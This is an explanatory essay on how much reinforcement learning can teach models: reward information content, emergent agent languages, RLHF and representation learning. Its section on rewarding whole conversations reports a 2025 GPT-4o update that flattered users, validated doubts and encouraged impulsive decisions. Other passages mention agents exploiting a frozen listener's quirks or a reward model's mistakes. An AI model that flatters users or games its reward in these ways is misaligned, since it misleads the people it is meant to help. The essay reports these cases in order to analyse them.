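RL can produce large gains in language models within a few hundred steps of training, which is puzzling if rewards carry so little information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post replying to Ord and Patel, accepts their count but argues that some bits are worth more than others. A reward is only about success, while most of the information in a text concerns wording that has no bearing on whether a task succeeds.

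A model can learn by imitating its own successful attempts. Imitation gives a signal at every token, so it would easily beat RL if bits per token were decisive, but according to the post RL does better. The post slightly overstates its case in calling the reward "all signal", since it also notes that an attempt can fail because the model left out the box around its answer. Such accidents average out only over many attempts.

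Adapters allow a more direct test. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that developers train while leaving the rest of a model unchanged. If RL teaches a model only a little information, a small adapter should be able to hold it. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) tested this by training Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the training could provide at most about 320,000 bits. Training an adapter of the smallest standard kind, with 3 million parameters, worked as well as training the whole model.

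The limit of one bit per attempt follows from the policy gradient. Everything in it except the advantage depends only on the attempt, which the model produced without knowing the reward, so only the advantage can carry new information about the reward. Thinking Machines Lab uses this limit to calculate that the first version of DeepSeek-R1, which trained on 5.3 million attempts, could have learned at most 5.3 million bits from them, or about two-thirds of a megabyte.

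*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) went much further, using a version of Qwen2.5 with 7.6 billion parameters. Training an adapter of just 13 parameters (26 bytes) with RL raised the model's score on school-level word problems from 76% to 91%. Training an adapter of the same size to imitate worked solutions raised it to only 83%. With 120 parameters, the model scored 95% with RL and 84% with imitation.

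The paper's explanation for the difference is much the same as the blog post's. Features that lead to success recur in rewarded attempts, while irrelevant ones cancel out. A worked solution doesn't show which of its features matter, so the model has to learn them all. The size of the gain is less certain than its direction, because another table in the paper gives the untrained model a score of 88% on the same kind of problem.

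Arithmetic and English can't fit into 26 bytes, so the pretrained model must already have had nearly everything it needed, and RL changed how the model used it. Morris and colleagues also found that larger models needed smaller updates to get close to their best performance. The adapter results therefore explain how a reward can be so effective with so few bits: most of the model's ability came from pretraining. They also support the low count of bits, at least for policy gradients.

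Patel now thinks that learning fewer bits may be an advantage, because the model changes only as much as the task requires. A dense signal can have this property too if it is about the right thing. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) first trained a model with RL and then used it as a teacher for a copy with a tiny adapter. The copy wrote its own attempts, and the teacher provided a signal at every token, so the dense signal depended on what the teacher had already learned from sparse rewards. On mathematics problems, the copy earned about 10% more reward than a tiny adapter trained directly with RL for the same number of steps. Across four kinds of task, the copies kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy, with updates that compressed to a size thousands of times smaller.

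None of these replies shows how a learner could start from nothing. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* concedes that RL can solve tasks only a few bits away from what the model already does, which excludes learning a language from scratch. By Ord's rough figures, GPT-4 was trained on about $10^{13}$ tokens of text at 3 bits each, or $3 \times 10^{13}$ bits. At one bit per attempt, a model would need 30 trillion attempts to get as much information from rewards, nearly 6 million times as many as DeepSeek used. Even if only one bit in a thousand mattered, it would need 30 billion attempts, and to get a full bit from each, it would have to succeed at half of them from the beginning.

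## Can an agent learn to converse from reward alone?

An untrained agent learning to talk from reward alone would face two difficulties. Almost none of its possible outputs are sentences, and words have meanings only because a community of speakers uses them the same way.

A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write $50{,}000^{20}$, or about $10^{94}$, different sequences of 20 tokens. If text carries about 3 bits per token, as Ord assumes, roughly $2^{60}$ of these sequences, or $10^{18}$, are ordinary English. A model that picked tokens at random would write an ordinary English sequence about once in $10^{76}$ attempts, and that sequence would probably be unrelated to what the other person had just said.

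A curriculum could make the search much shorter. A teacher could begin by rewarding single-token words, each of which a random guess would hit about once in 50,000 attempts. The agent could then build phrases from the words it had learned, just as it could open a combination lock one press at a time if the lock revealed each correct press.

However, small steps don't determine what the words should mean. Suppose two agents have ten signals and ten things to talk about. One agent sees a thing and sends a signal, and both get a reward if the other picks the right thing. (The philosopher David Lewis used games like this to explain how conventions arise.) There are $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ ways to pair the signals with the things, and each earns the full reward if both agents use it. If the signals are English words for the ten things, only one of these pairings matches their English meanings. It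 earns no more than the others, so more practice only makes the agents better at whichever pairing they happened to start using.

If the partner spoke English, only the English code would work. An agent that tried the words systematically and remembered the results would learn all ten after at most 45 wrong guesses (nine for the first thing, eight for the second, and so on). But the agent would then be learning English from a person, and current RL methods need far more than 45 attempts. Researchers have therefore mostly had agents practise with each other or with another program.

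### Codes that agents invent

In 2016 and 2017, several groups reported that agents rewarded for cooperating had developed a language that people could interpret. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) tested how far this depended on the rules of the game the agents play. In its game, an answering agent sees an object with a colour, a style and a shape. Each attribute has four possible values, so there are 64 objects. A questioning agent can't see the object and has to find out two of its attributes, such as colour and shape. The agents exchange single symbols for two rounds, and then the questioner guesses. Both agents get a reward of 1 if both attributes are right and −10 otherwise.

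With 64 symbols each, the agents guessed every training object correctly, but they did so by ignoring the questions. The answerer gave each object its own pair of symbols, so that 14 followed by 31 meant a filled red triangle. The agents had no agreed pair for objects they had not seen in training, and only 25.6% of their guesses about those objects were right.

Kottur and colleagues then cut the vocabularies to three question symbols, one for each attribute, and twelve answer symbols, one for each value. The agents still didn't use them that way. An answer symbol could mean different things in the first and second rounds, and success on new objects rose only to 38.5%. The code became consistent when the answerer had just four symbols and kept no memory between rounds. One question symbol now always meant shape, and the answer "1" always meant blue when the question was about colour. Success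 on new objects reached 74.4%.

This suggests that limits on memory and vocabulary can push agents towards some features of human language, such as building a message out of reusable parts, but not towards any particular human language. There are $3! \times (4!)^3 = 82{,}944$ ways to assign the symbols in a code as orderly as this one, and all work equally well. The experimenters also had to remove the agents' easier options one at a time before the agents developed an orderly code.

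According to *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), a typical experiment still gives agents a small vocabulary and one token per step. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) notes that the codes agents invent often take a great deal of experience to learn and tend to be brittle and hard to interpret. Interpreting these codes has become a research problem of its own, and *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) tries to automate the process.

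*Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) adjusts the settings of such games to produce codes that more closely resemble human language. It measures success by how much training on a code helps a model later learn a human language. A code could score well even if a person would understand none of its words.

### Learning words from instructions

Agents don't have to invent a language if their environment already uses one. In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, Hermann, Hill and colleagues (2017) put an untrained agent in a simulated room with two objects and gave it a one-word English instruction, such as the name of a shape or colour. The agent earned 1 point for walking to the right object and lost 1 point for walking to the wrong one. The designers' choice of instructions fixed the meaning of each of the 59 words, so the agent could not make up its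 own code.

An agent that walks to either object at random is right half the time, so the task is nothing like a combination lock. Yet an agent that learned only from reward showed no progress after millions of attempts. It had to learn to see objects, move towards them and connect words with what it saw from an occasional reward of +1 or −1.

Hermann and colleagues then gave the agent more to learn from. It predicted the next image from the current image and its own action, and it predicted the words of the instruction from what it saw. It also predicted its rewards and replayed past experience to improve its value estimates. The agent that did all of this learned fastest. An agent that already knew 20 shape names also learned 20 new ones much faster than an agent that knew only two.

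This moderately extended agent learned from its own experience what some real English words refer to, and it could follow some instructions it had not seen before. But it never had to reply, and understanding an instruction like "pick the pink striped ladder" is a small part of holding a conversation.

### Drifting away from English

Agents that start out using English may lose it when they are trained on reward. For *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 negotiations in which two people divided up some books, hats and balls. Each person could score up to 10 points, based on item values that only they knew, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. A network first learned to imitate these dialogues, then practised against a copy of itself, with the points it won as its reward.

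When both copies learned from reward, their messages diverged from human language. The points depend only on who gets which items, so two agents lose nothing by changing their wording together. Lewis and colleagues dealt with this by freezing one copy and training the other on human dialogues after every four rounds of RL.

RL training raised the agent's average score against its practice partner, the frozen copy, from the imitator's 5.4 points to 7.1. Against people, its average fell from 4.7 to 4.3, because fewer negotiations ended in a deal (67.3%, down from 76.5%). Agents trained to win points tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn. That worked on the frozen copy, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing.

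Researchers now call the change in what words mean semantic drift. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues, 2025) says that freezing the listener largely prevents it, but cites evidence that a speaker can still learn to exploit a frozen listener's quirks. Another remedy is to train agents on human language alongside the reward, and *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes several ways to do this. The problem has also occurred in large networks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first version of DeepSeek-R1, mixed languages in its reasoning.

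### Conventions in Diplomacy

Experiments with the board game Diplomacy show how badly mismatched conventions can hurt even very strong players. Seven players compete for control of a map of Europe and must form temporary alliances to make progress. People normally negotiate between moves, but researchers often study a version in which players can communicate only through their moves.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained to play the silent version of Diplomacy without human data. In a two-player variant, where there is nobody to cooperate with, DORA beat top human players with an average score of 78% after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, where equally good players would each score one-seventh, or 14.3%, a single DORA scored only 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, an agent trained partly on human games.

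A single SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%, so DORA was not simply the weaker agent. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained DORA a second time from a different random start. When one agent from either run played six from the other, it scored between 3% and 8%. Both runs used the same algorithm and rules, so they had probably settled on different conventions. For example, when two allies attack a third player, one must attack and the other must support exactly that attack. Either ally can take either role, as long as both expect the same arrangement.

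Learning from human games before RL training changed the result. An agent trained this way scored 36.3% among six SearchBots but only 3.2% among DORAs, so it had become good at cooperating with players who had learned from people rather than with players in general.

The next Diplomacy agent kept its link to human play throughout training. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, had it maximise

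$$u(\pi) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

where $u(\pi)$ is the expected reward of the policy $\pi$, and $\tau$ is a policy that imitates human players. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. A large $\lambda$ keeps the agent close to human play, and a small one lets it go further in pursuit of reward. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two versions of this agent had the highest average scores of anyone who played more than two games.

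Its designers doubted that an agent could learn to negotiate in words without human data. They wrote that an agent trained from scratch with an open channel for messages "would almost certainly not converge to using English". Their reasoning is the same as in the example of the ten signals. More computation would not help, because the agent's training contains no information about which language people speak.

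Later in 2022, the Meta team added conversation. Their agent Cicero played the full game against people in an online league (*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, 2022). It used RL and planning to choose its strategy, and a language model to write messages in support of the moves it planned. The language model learned to write from human text, including messages from players on webDiplomacy.net, according to *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). Across 40 games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once.

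### Could reward replace some of the text?

Children hear far fewer words than a large language model reads, and they get responses when they speak. An agent might therefore need less text if it could learn from such responses. The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition to train language models on at most 100 million words, tested this idea in 2025 with a new "interaction" track. In this track, a small student model could get scores, corrections or new text from a larger teacher model (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*).

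*Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) won the track with RL. Its student wrote 331,200 short stories. The teacher gave every story up to 3 points each for readability, coherence and creativity, and the reward added a small bonus for length. The researchers started RL at different points in the student's pretraining to find out how much text it needed before RL.

A student that had seen only 20 million words learned to write longer stories, which earned the bonus, but the teacher still gave them almost no points. RL started to improve the stories once the student had seen somewhere between 20 and 50 million words. With 90 million, RL raised the average to 2.3 points out of 9, more than a student with 500 million words and no RL scored. Mayer Martins and colleagues conclude that RL with 1 million words of input improved storytelling as much as 410 million more words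 of pretraining.

That comparison favours RL, because RL trained the student on the teacher's score and the students were then compared on that same score. The teacher had also learned from far more text than the student would ever see. On the competition's own tests, RL barely changed the students' grammar, although the student with the most pretraining became slightly better at keeping track of objects in a story (33.1% correct, up from 30.3%). RL took about 20 hours on one graphics processor, while pretraining on 900 million words took less than 10.

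Stöpler and colleagues tried rewarding a model for being understood, which is closer to the reward a child might get. A speaker model reads a passage and summarises it, and a frozen listener model answers a question using only the summary. The speaker's reward depends on how well that answer matches the correct one. The speaker could otherwise copy the whole passage, so the researchers subtracted a penalty for length.

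The speaker responded by leaving out small words such as "the" and "of", and its judgement of grammar got worse. A different penalty, on text to which the listener assigned low probability, left the grammar about the same, but no experiment improved it. Broken grammar did make the listener's answers worse, so the reward contained some information about grammar, but a message can be clear without being grammatical.

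*Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM (But Neither Is Developmentally Inspired Reinforcement Learning)* (2025) reports a similar disappointment. In the 2025 competition, the winning interactive model had an overall score of 37.6, against 43.5 for the best baseline trained on text alone. Much of this gap came from network design, since a text-only model of the same basic design as the winner scored 36.2. RL may have helped a little, but better ways of learning from text helped more. For 2026, Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, dropped interaction as a separate track because it had attracted too few entries and none had beaten the best text-only models. Competitors may still use up to 100 million rewards from a teacher.

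### What reward adds once a model can talk

A base model continues text, and a likely continuation of a question may be another question. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains such a model to give replies that people prefer. It usually begins with imitation, in which people write good replies to sample requests and the model learns to produce similar ones.

The model then writes several replies to each new request, and people compare them. A second network, the reward model, learns to give every reply a score $r$ that predicts these comparisons. The usual assumption is that people prefer reply A to reply B with probability

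$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

so a lead of 2 points means that people should choose A about 88% of the time. The reward model can then score millions of replies that no person has read.

In the last stage, RL trains the language model to write replies with high scores. For a request $x$ and a reply $y$, the reward is

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

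where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The second term penalises a reply that has become more likely than it used to be. Its average over the model's own replies is $\beta$ times a KL divergence, so it works like the penalty that tied the Diplomacy agent to human play. It keeps the language from drifting, and it limits how far the model can go in exploiting mistakes in the reward model.

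The policy that best balances score and penalty has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a model answers a question directly 10% of the time and evades it 90% of the time, and a direct answer scores 1 point more. The best policy answers directly 45% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$ and 94% of the time with $\beta = 0.2$. RLHF can turn a rare kind of reply into the usual one, but it does so by reweighting replies the model could already write. With $\beta = 0.2$, a reply that started with a chance of one in $10^{76}$ would have to score 35 points more than the model's usual reply to become as likely, and the model would first have to generate it during training.

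The best-known early demonstration is InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Human raters preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model's advantage was that it was better at doing what people asked, not that it had more knowledge. Part of that improvement came from imitating replies written by people, before any RL.

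### Rewarding a whole conversation

Standard RLHF scores one reply at a time, which can discourage a model from asking questions. Suppose a user asks for help with a speech and doesn't mention the occasion. A complete draft looks more helpful than a question about the occasion, so it may well get the higher score, even if the user then spends half an hour correcting it.

*CollabLLM* (2025) instead scores a reply by what it leads to. A program simulates several ways in which the conversation might continue after the reply, and the reply's reward is the average score of the resulting conversations:

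$$\text{reward}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{future}}\big[R(\text{conversation so far} + \text{future} \mid g)\big]$$

Here $m_j$ is the model's reply at turn $j$, and $R$ measures how well the whole conversation serves the user's goal $g$. A question about the audience can now earn a high reward if the simulated user's answer leads to a better speech. In a study with 201 people, this training raised users' satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%.

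Lewis and colleagues used a similar idea in 2017 to choose messages during a negotiation. Their agent considered ten candidate messages, simulated five continuations of each, and sent the one expected to earn the most points. CollabLLM uses simulated conversations during training, so the model learns to give far-sighted replies without simulating anything when it talks to a user. Both methods rely on a model that has already learned from text how people respond. Simulation can also fail as it did for the negotiating agent, if real people are less patient than simulated ones.

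Somebody still has to decide what counts as a good conversation. Negotiators can count points, but there is no such score for giving advice, company or an honest opinion, and a reply can please a person without helping them. OpenAI ran into this problem when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

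OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. People sometimes rate agreeable replies more highly, and OpenAI thought that the new reward had weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its tests before the release did not catch the problem. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because automated evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it.

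The ratings were genuine reactions from the people the model was supposed to help, but users gave them too early to know whether it had helped. Someone who hears that a weak business plan is brilliant can give a thumbs-up within seconds, but may not find out for a year that the plan was bad. A reward based on how the business did would be closer to the grounded rewards that Silver and Sutton recommend, but it would arrive long after the conversation and depend on many other things. Simulating the next few turns of the conversation, as CollabLLM does, would not capture an outcome that far ahead.

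### Is predicting text enough?

"Reward is enough", by Silver and colleagues, argues that predicting text leaves out the purpose of language, which is to bring something about. A salesperson chooses words that lead to sales, a politician chooses words that win votes, and each has to adjust when the words don't work. What is worth saying also depends on the speaker's situation, and no collection of text covers every situation that will arise. This argument is an instance of the paper's general point that prediction alone cannot choose an action.

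The experiments partly support this. The negotiator that Lewis and colleagues trained only to imitate people wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, scoring 4.7 points to its human partners' 5.8. Cicero needed a plan to produce useful messages. InstructGPT and CollabLLM became more useful when their training took account of what people wanted from a reply.

But prediction can teach more than the argument implies. People wrote most of the text for some purpose, and a model that can work out a writer's purpose will predict the next sentence better. If a negotiator keeps asking about the hats, for example, a model can better predict her next message by inferring that she wants them. The imitating negotiator reached a deal with people 76.5% of the time without ever receiving a reward, so it had learned at least something about how to achieve a goal.

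Having a purpose also doesn't determine which words an agent will use. Kottur and colleagues' agents achieved their purpose nearly every time, using a code that nobody else could follow. Silver and colleagues could reply that those agents lived in a tiny world without people, and that an agent rewarded for dealing with English speakers would have every reason to learn English. That is true, so the difficulty with conventions doesn't refute their hypothesis. But such an agent would still have to get its English from people, either by reading what they had written or by talking to them.

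So far, only larger systems have learned to hold an open-ended conversation with people. Agents trained on reward alone have invented codes for small artificial worlds, and the moderate extension of Hermann and colleagues learned to follow short instructions in English. An untrained agent surrounded by patient English speakers might get further, because their reactions would show it which words work. It would need an enormous number of those reactions at first, when nearly everything it said would be gibberish. The BabyLM student didn't start from gibberish, and it still needed to see more than 20 million words before its teacher's scores helped it much.

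## Can an agent learn rich representations from reward alone?

Hermann and colleagues trained an agent to follow English instructions. It had to learn to see objects before it could learn words for them, and reward alone was not enough to teach it to see. A neural network turns an image, which is a large grid of pixel values, into a shorter list of numbers, called a representation, that the rest of the network uses. A rich representation contains many facts about the scene, including some that no task has needed so far, so an agent can take up a new task without learning to see again.

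### What reward leaves out

Suppose a robot sorts parcels that are red or blue, large or small, and taped or tied, with all eight kinds equally common. The robot earns a reward of 1 if it puts a red parcel on the left or a blue one on the right, and 0 otherwise. It can get a perfect score with a representation that contains only colour, which is one of the three bits needed to describe a parcel.

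If the owner starts rewarding the robot for sorting parcels by size instead, that representation is useless. Each group is half large and half small, so any rule based on it is right 50% of the time. The robot has to learn to detect size from the pixels. A robot that had learned to reconstruct the whole image from its representation would have had to encode all three bits from the start, so it would now only have to learn which one earned the reward.

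A real network might do slightly better than this. Representing size neither raises nor lowers the robot's reward, and a large network with random starting parameters may encode some information about size by chance. The reward in the example is also unusually narrow. If the owner switched among three sorting rules and told the robot which one applied, the robot would have to represent all three features to do well. Silver and colleagues could make the same point about their kitchen robot, since nearly everything in a kitchen eventually affects its cleanliness. How much of the world an agent learns to represent from reward therefore depends on how many features affect the reward and how often the agent experiences those effects.

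Burfoot (2011) argues in *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* that reward cannot plausibly drive perceptual learning, because some features matter too rarely. In his example, a rabbit that has eaten only harmless leaves tries an unfamiliar plant with hook-shaped, wavy-edged leaves and nearly dies. To survive, it has to recognise that plant after a single bad meal, which it can do if it already perceives the shapes, edges and veins of leaves. But every earlier leaf had brought much the same reward, so to earn that reward the rabbit had only needed to see thin green things growing on bushes. Burfoot concludes that its brain must have learned to perceive leaves by some other principle, and he favours one that depends only on the raw data, such as finding a compact description of everything the animal sees.

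One reply is that rabbits may inherit much of their perception from evolution, but a network with random parameters inherits nothing. Another is that real leaves differ in taste and nourishment, so a rabbit learns something about them even from an ordinary meal. The argument is strongest for details that have never mattered before, and a general intelligence would often face those.

### Blocking one signal at a time

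A direct test is to take an agent that learns its representation from both reward and images, and remove one of the two signals. The Dreamer agents suit this test. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2023) describes DreamerV3, the third version. Its world model has an encoder that turns each image into a representation, and a second network that predicts the next representation from the earlier ones and the agent's actions. Other parts of the model use the representation to reconstruct the image and predict the reward. The agent learns its policy and values from runs of about 15 steps simulated in the world model.

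When a prediction is wrong, training sends corrections, called gradients, back through the network. Gradients from reconstruction push the encoder to represent what is in the image, and gradients from reward and value push it to represent what affects the reward. The researchers blocked one set or the other just before it reached the representation. For example, when they blocked the reward and value gradients, the agent still learned to predict and pursue rewards, but with a representation that reward had not shaped.

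*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025), the published version of the work, reports that DreamerV3's performance on 14 varied tasks depended mostly on the gradients from reconstruction. According to the preprint by Hafner and colleagues, the reward and value gradients further improved performance on only some of the tasks.

*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) reports numbers from a similar experiment on the previous version, DreamerV2. It blocked the gradients from either images or reward prediction and trained the agent on 55 Atari games. In the table, scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and a professional player gets 1.

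| Gradients that shaped the representation | Median score | Games better than the full agent | Games worse | Games tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and reward | 1.64 | – | – | – |
| Images only | 1.68 | 15 | 22 | 18 |
| Reward only | 0.04 | 3 | 51 | 1 |

The agent played hardly better than at random without the image gradients, but its median score stayed about the same without the reward gradients. The paper suggests that a representation may generalise better to new situations if it is not tied to the rewards the agent has already seen.

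The experiment probably understates how well reward works as a learning signal. Dreamer also trains its representations to be easy to predict, and the easiest representation to predict is one that never changes and contains no information. Reconstruction normally prevents this. Blocking the image gradients left the pressure towards simple representations in place, with only the reward predictions to counteract it. DreamerV3 limits this pressure but does not remove it.

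MuZero, a DeepMind agent that learns its world model without reconstructing images, shows that reward can do much better. In a comparison by Hafner and colleagues, its median Atari score after 200 million frames was 6.9 times the professional's, against 8.3 for DreamerV3. But MuZero also searches through possible moves before it acts, and *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* reports that training it for that many frames takes 80 days on one accelerator chip, compared with 10 for DreamerV2. Still, reward can shape a representation good enough to play most Atari games.

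Reconstruction can miss small details that matter. DreamerV2 did badly at Video Pinball, and "Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models" hypothesizes that this is because the ball is a single pixel. A model that leaves out the ball makes almost no reconstruction error, although the whole game depends on it. If so, this is the reverse of the parcel problem, where an agent learning from reward alone ignores details that don't affect its reward.

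All of these agents played the games they had trained on, and nobody moved the reward to another feature. The experiments therefore measure how efficiently each signal builds a useful representation for one task, but give little evidence of how well that representation would serve a different one.

### More tasks for the same network

An older approach keeps the ordinary reward-driven agent and gives its network extra problems to solve. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) did this with an agent called UNREAL. It explored three-dimensional mazes from a first-person view, earning 1 point for each apple and 10 for reaching the goal.

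UNREAL's network had two main extra tasks. One was to predict from three recent frames whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero. Because rewards were rare, the researchers chose training examples so that half ended in a reward. The other task was to learn which actions would most change the pixels in each cell of a grid dividing the screen. UNREAL learned these actions only to train the layers that processed images, and never used them to navigate. All the tasks shared those layers, so anything they learned to detect for one task was available to the others.

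With the extra tasks, the agent averaged 87% of an expert human's score on the mazes, up from 54%, and learned about ten times as fast. It also did better than an agent whose only extra task was reconstruction. Jaderberg and colleagues explain the difference with the example of a baby that wants to see as much red as possible. The baby only has to notice the colour to reconstruct a red image, but to see more red it has to learn to bring objects closer, crawl towards them, or cry until a parent fetches one, and those skills are useful for many other goals.

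Controlling pixels is itself reinforcement learning. For each grid cell $c$, the network maximises a made-up reward $R^{(c)}$ alongside the real one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] + \lambda \sum_{c} \mathbb{E}_{\pi_c}\big[R^{(c)}\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy the agent follows, $\pi_c$ is the policy for changing cell $c$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the extra tasks count. Together, the made-up rewards depend on everything that moves on the screen, so training on them encourages the network to represent all of it. Since many rewards together can train a network to see, UNREAL suggests that a single reward trains perception poorly mainly because it depends on too little of what is on the screen.

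Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, went further and trained agents without any reward. Their simulated robots had to reach whatever position they were told to reach. The method, contrastive RL, turns this into a matching problem. The network sees a state $s$, an action $a$ and a set of $K$ later states. One of these, $g$, really did follow in the same attempt, and the others come from different attempts. The network gives each candidate a score $f$, and training minimises

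$$-\log \frac{e^{f(s,a,g)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f(s,a,g_j)}}$$

which is small when the true future gets the highest score. The policy then chooses actions that give the desired goal a high score. With 256 candidates, finding the right one provides up to 8 bits, and the agent can practise on every step it has taken, even in an attempt that never reached its goal.

RL networks usually have two to five layers, far fewer than the networks behind language models. Going from 4 layers to as many as 64 multiplied the performance of contrastive RL by 2 to 5 on tasks with a robot arm, and by more than 50 on some tasks with a simulated humanoid. Performance often jumped as the network got deeper. A humanoid with a 4-layer network fell over or threw itself towards the goal, while one with 16 layers walked there upright. With 256 layers, it learned to vault over a wall.

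The deeper networks also had better representations. In one maze, an ant-like robot had to first move away from its goal to get round a wall. A 4-layer network gave high scores to positions close to the goal in a straight line, even with the wall in between. A 64-layer network had learned the layout, and its scores rose along the actual route. Deep networks could also combine short trips into longer ones. After training only on goals up to 3 units away, a 64-layer agent sometimes reached goals 6 units away.

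Standard methods that learned values from a sparse reward gained nothing from more than 4 layers. This supports the view that large networks need a richer signal than reward, but these methods also differ from contrastive RL in how they calculate what the network should learn, which could also explain the result. More depth did not reliably help contrastive RL either. Wang and colleagues found little benefit when the agent learned from a fixed set of recordings, or when a shallow network had gathered the experience and explored too little of the maze.

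### When a representation shrinks

Learning values can damage a representation that was already good. Many RL methods train a network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the return expected after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The target for this estimate is

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward the agent received and $s'$ is the state it reached. Part of the target is the network's own earlier estimate, which is why the method is called bootstrapping. This is how values spread backwards through a maze from the exit.

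In *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) measured how bootstrapping affects the last layer of features before the output. They calculated these features for many situations and counted the fewest independent directions whose sizes, called singular values, added up to at least 99% of the total for all directions. This count is the effective rank. If four directions had sizes of 90, 9, 0.5 and 0.5, the first two would make up 99% of the total, so the effective rank would be 2. A network with a low effective rank treats many different situations as nearly the same.

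The effective rank fell sharply during training. In networks that learned Atari games from recorded play, only 20 to 100 of the 512 possible directions remained in use, and the agents generally played worse as the number dropped. Four times as much data did not prevent the collapse. For agents that gathered their own experience, more updates per environment step made the collapse happen sooner. This is a serious obstacle to sample efficiency, because the obvious way to learn more from scarce experience is to train on it more often.

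The effective rank did not collapse when Kumar and colleagues trained the network on the returns the agent had actually received. These returns come from the same rewards but involve no bootstrapping, so reward itself did not cause the collapse seen with bootstrapping.

Their mathematical analysis, which makes some simplifying assumptions, explains how bootstrapping causes the problem. In each round, the network reproduces its previous estimates imperfectly, keeping most of some directions and little of others, and training then adds the rewards again. A direction that keeps 90% of its size each round builds up to $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$ times its original size, while one that keeps 10% builds up to only about 1.1 times. The two start equal, but after many rounds the first is nine times as large, and the second has little effect on the network's estimates.

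Penalizing the network for relying on a few large directions improved results on recorded Atari games. Later researchers mostly changed the network or the way it learns values. According to Wang and colleagues, Farebrother and colleagues (2024) had the network choose among ranges of values instead of predicting a single number, which allowed deeper networks to be trained. DreamerV3 estimates values in much the same way. Others added shortcuts that carry information past a layer unchanged. With these, wider networks worked better, but adding depth helped little. These changes make value learning more stable, but they do not train the agent to represent anything that has no effect on reward.

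### Where reward taught a network a great deal

AlphaZero, which never studied human games, is the best evidence that reward can produce a rich representation. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked inside its network for concepts that human players use but that it was never taught, such as the balance of material and threats against the king. They tried to predict each concept's value in a given position from a weighted sum of the network's internal activity. They succeeded for many concepts, and many of these predictions became more accurate as training progressed.

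A successful prediction shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it to choose a move. The method also finds only concepts that somebody thought to look for. Even so, AlphaZero's network represented far more than a player needs to tell legal moves from illegal ones.

Chess suits learning from reward unusually well. A chessboard has no irrelevant background, and almost any fact about the position can affect who wins. AlphaZero also played against itself, so its opponent was always about as strong as it was. This made the results hard to predict, and a result provides the most information when it is hard to predict. AlphaZero's search provided much more information, because the network learned to match the probabilities that the search assigned to all the legal moves, which gave it a detailed target for every position.

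A different kind of evidence comes from multimodal language models, which connect a vision encoder to a language model and can answer questions about images. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training them further on the same 20,000 examples, each with an image, a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate the preferred answer, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

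The researchers then detached the vision encoder and tested how well a simple classifier could recognise the contents of photographs from its output. Encoders trained with DPO did better, typically by almost 2 percentage points. They were also better at locating objects within an image.

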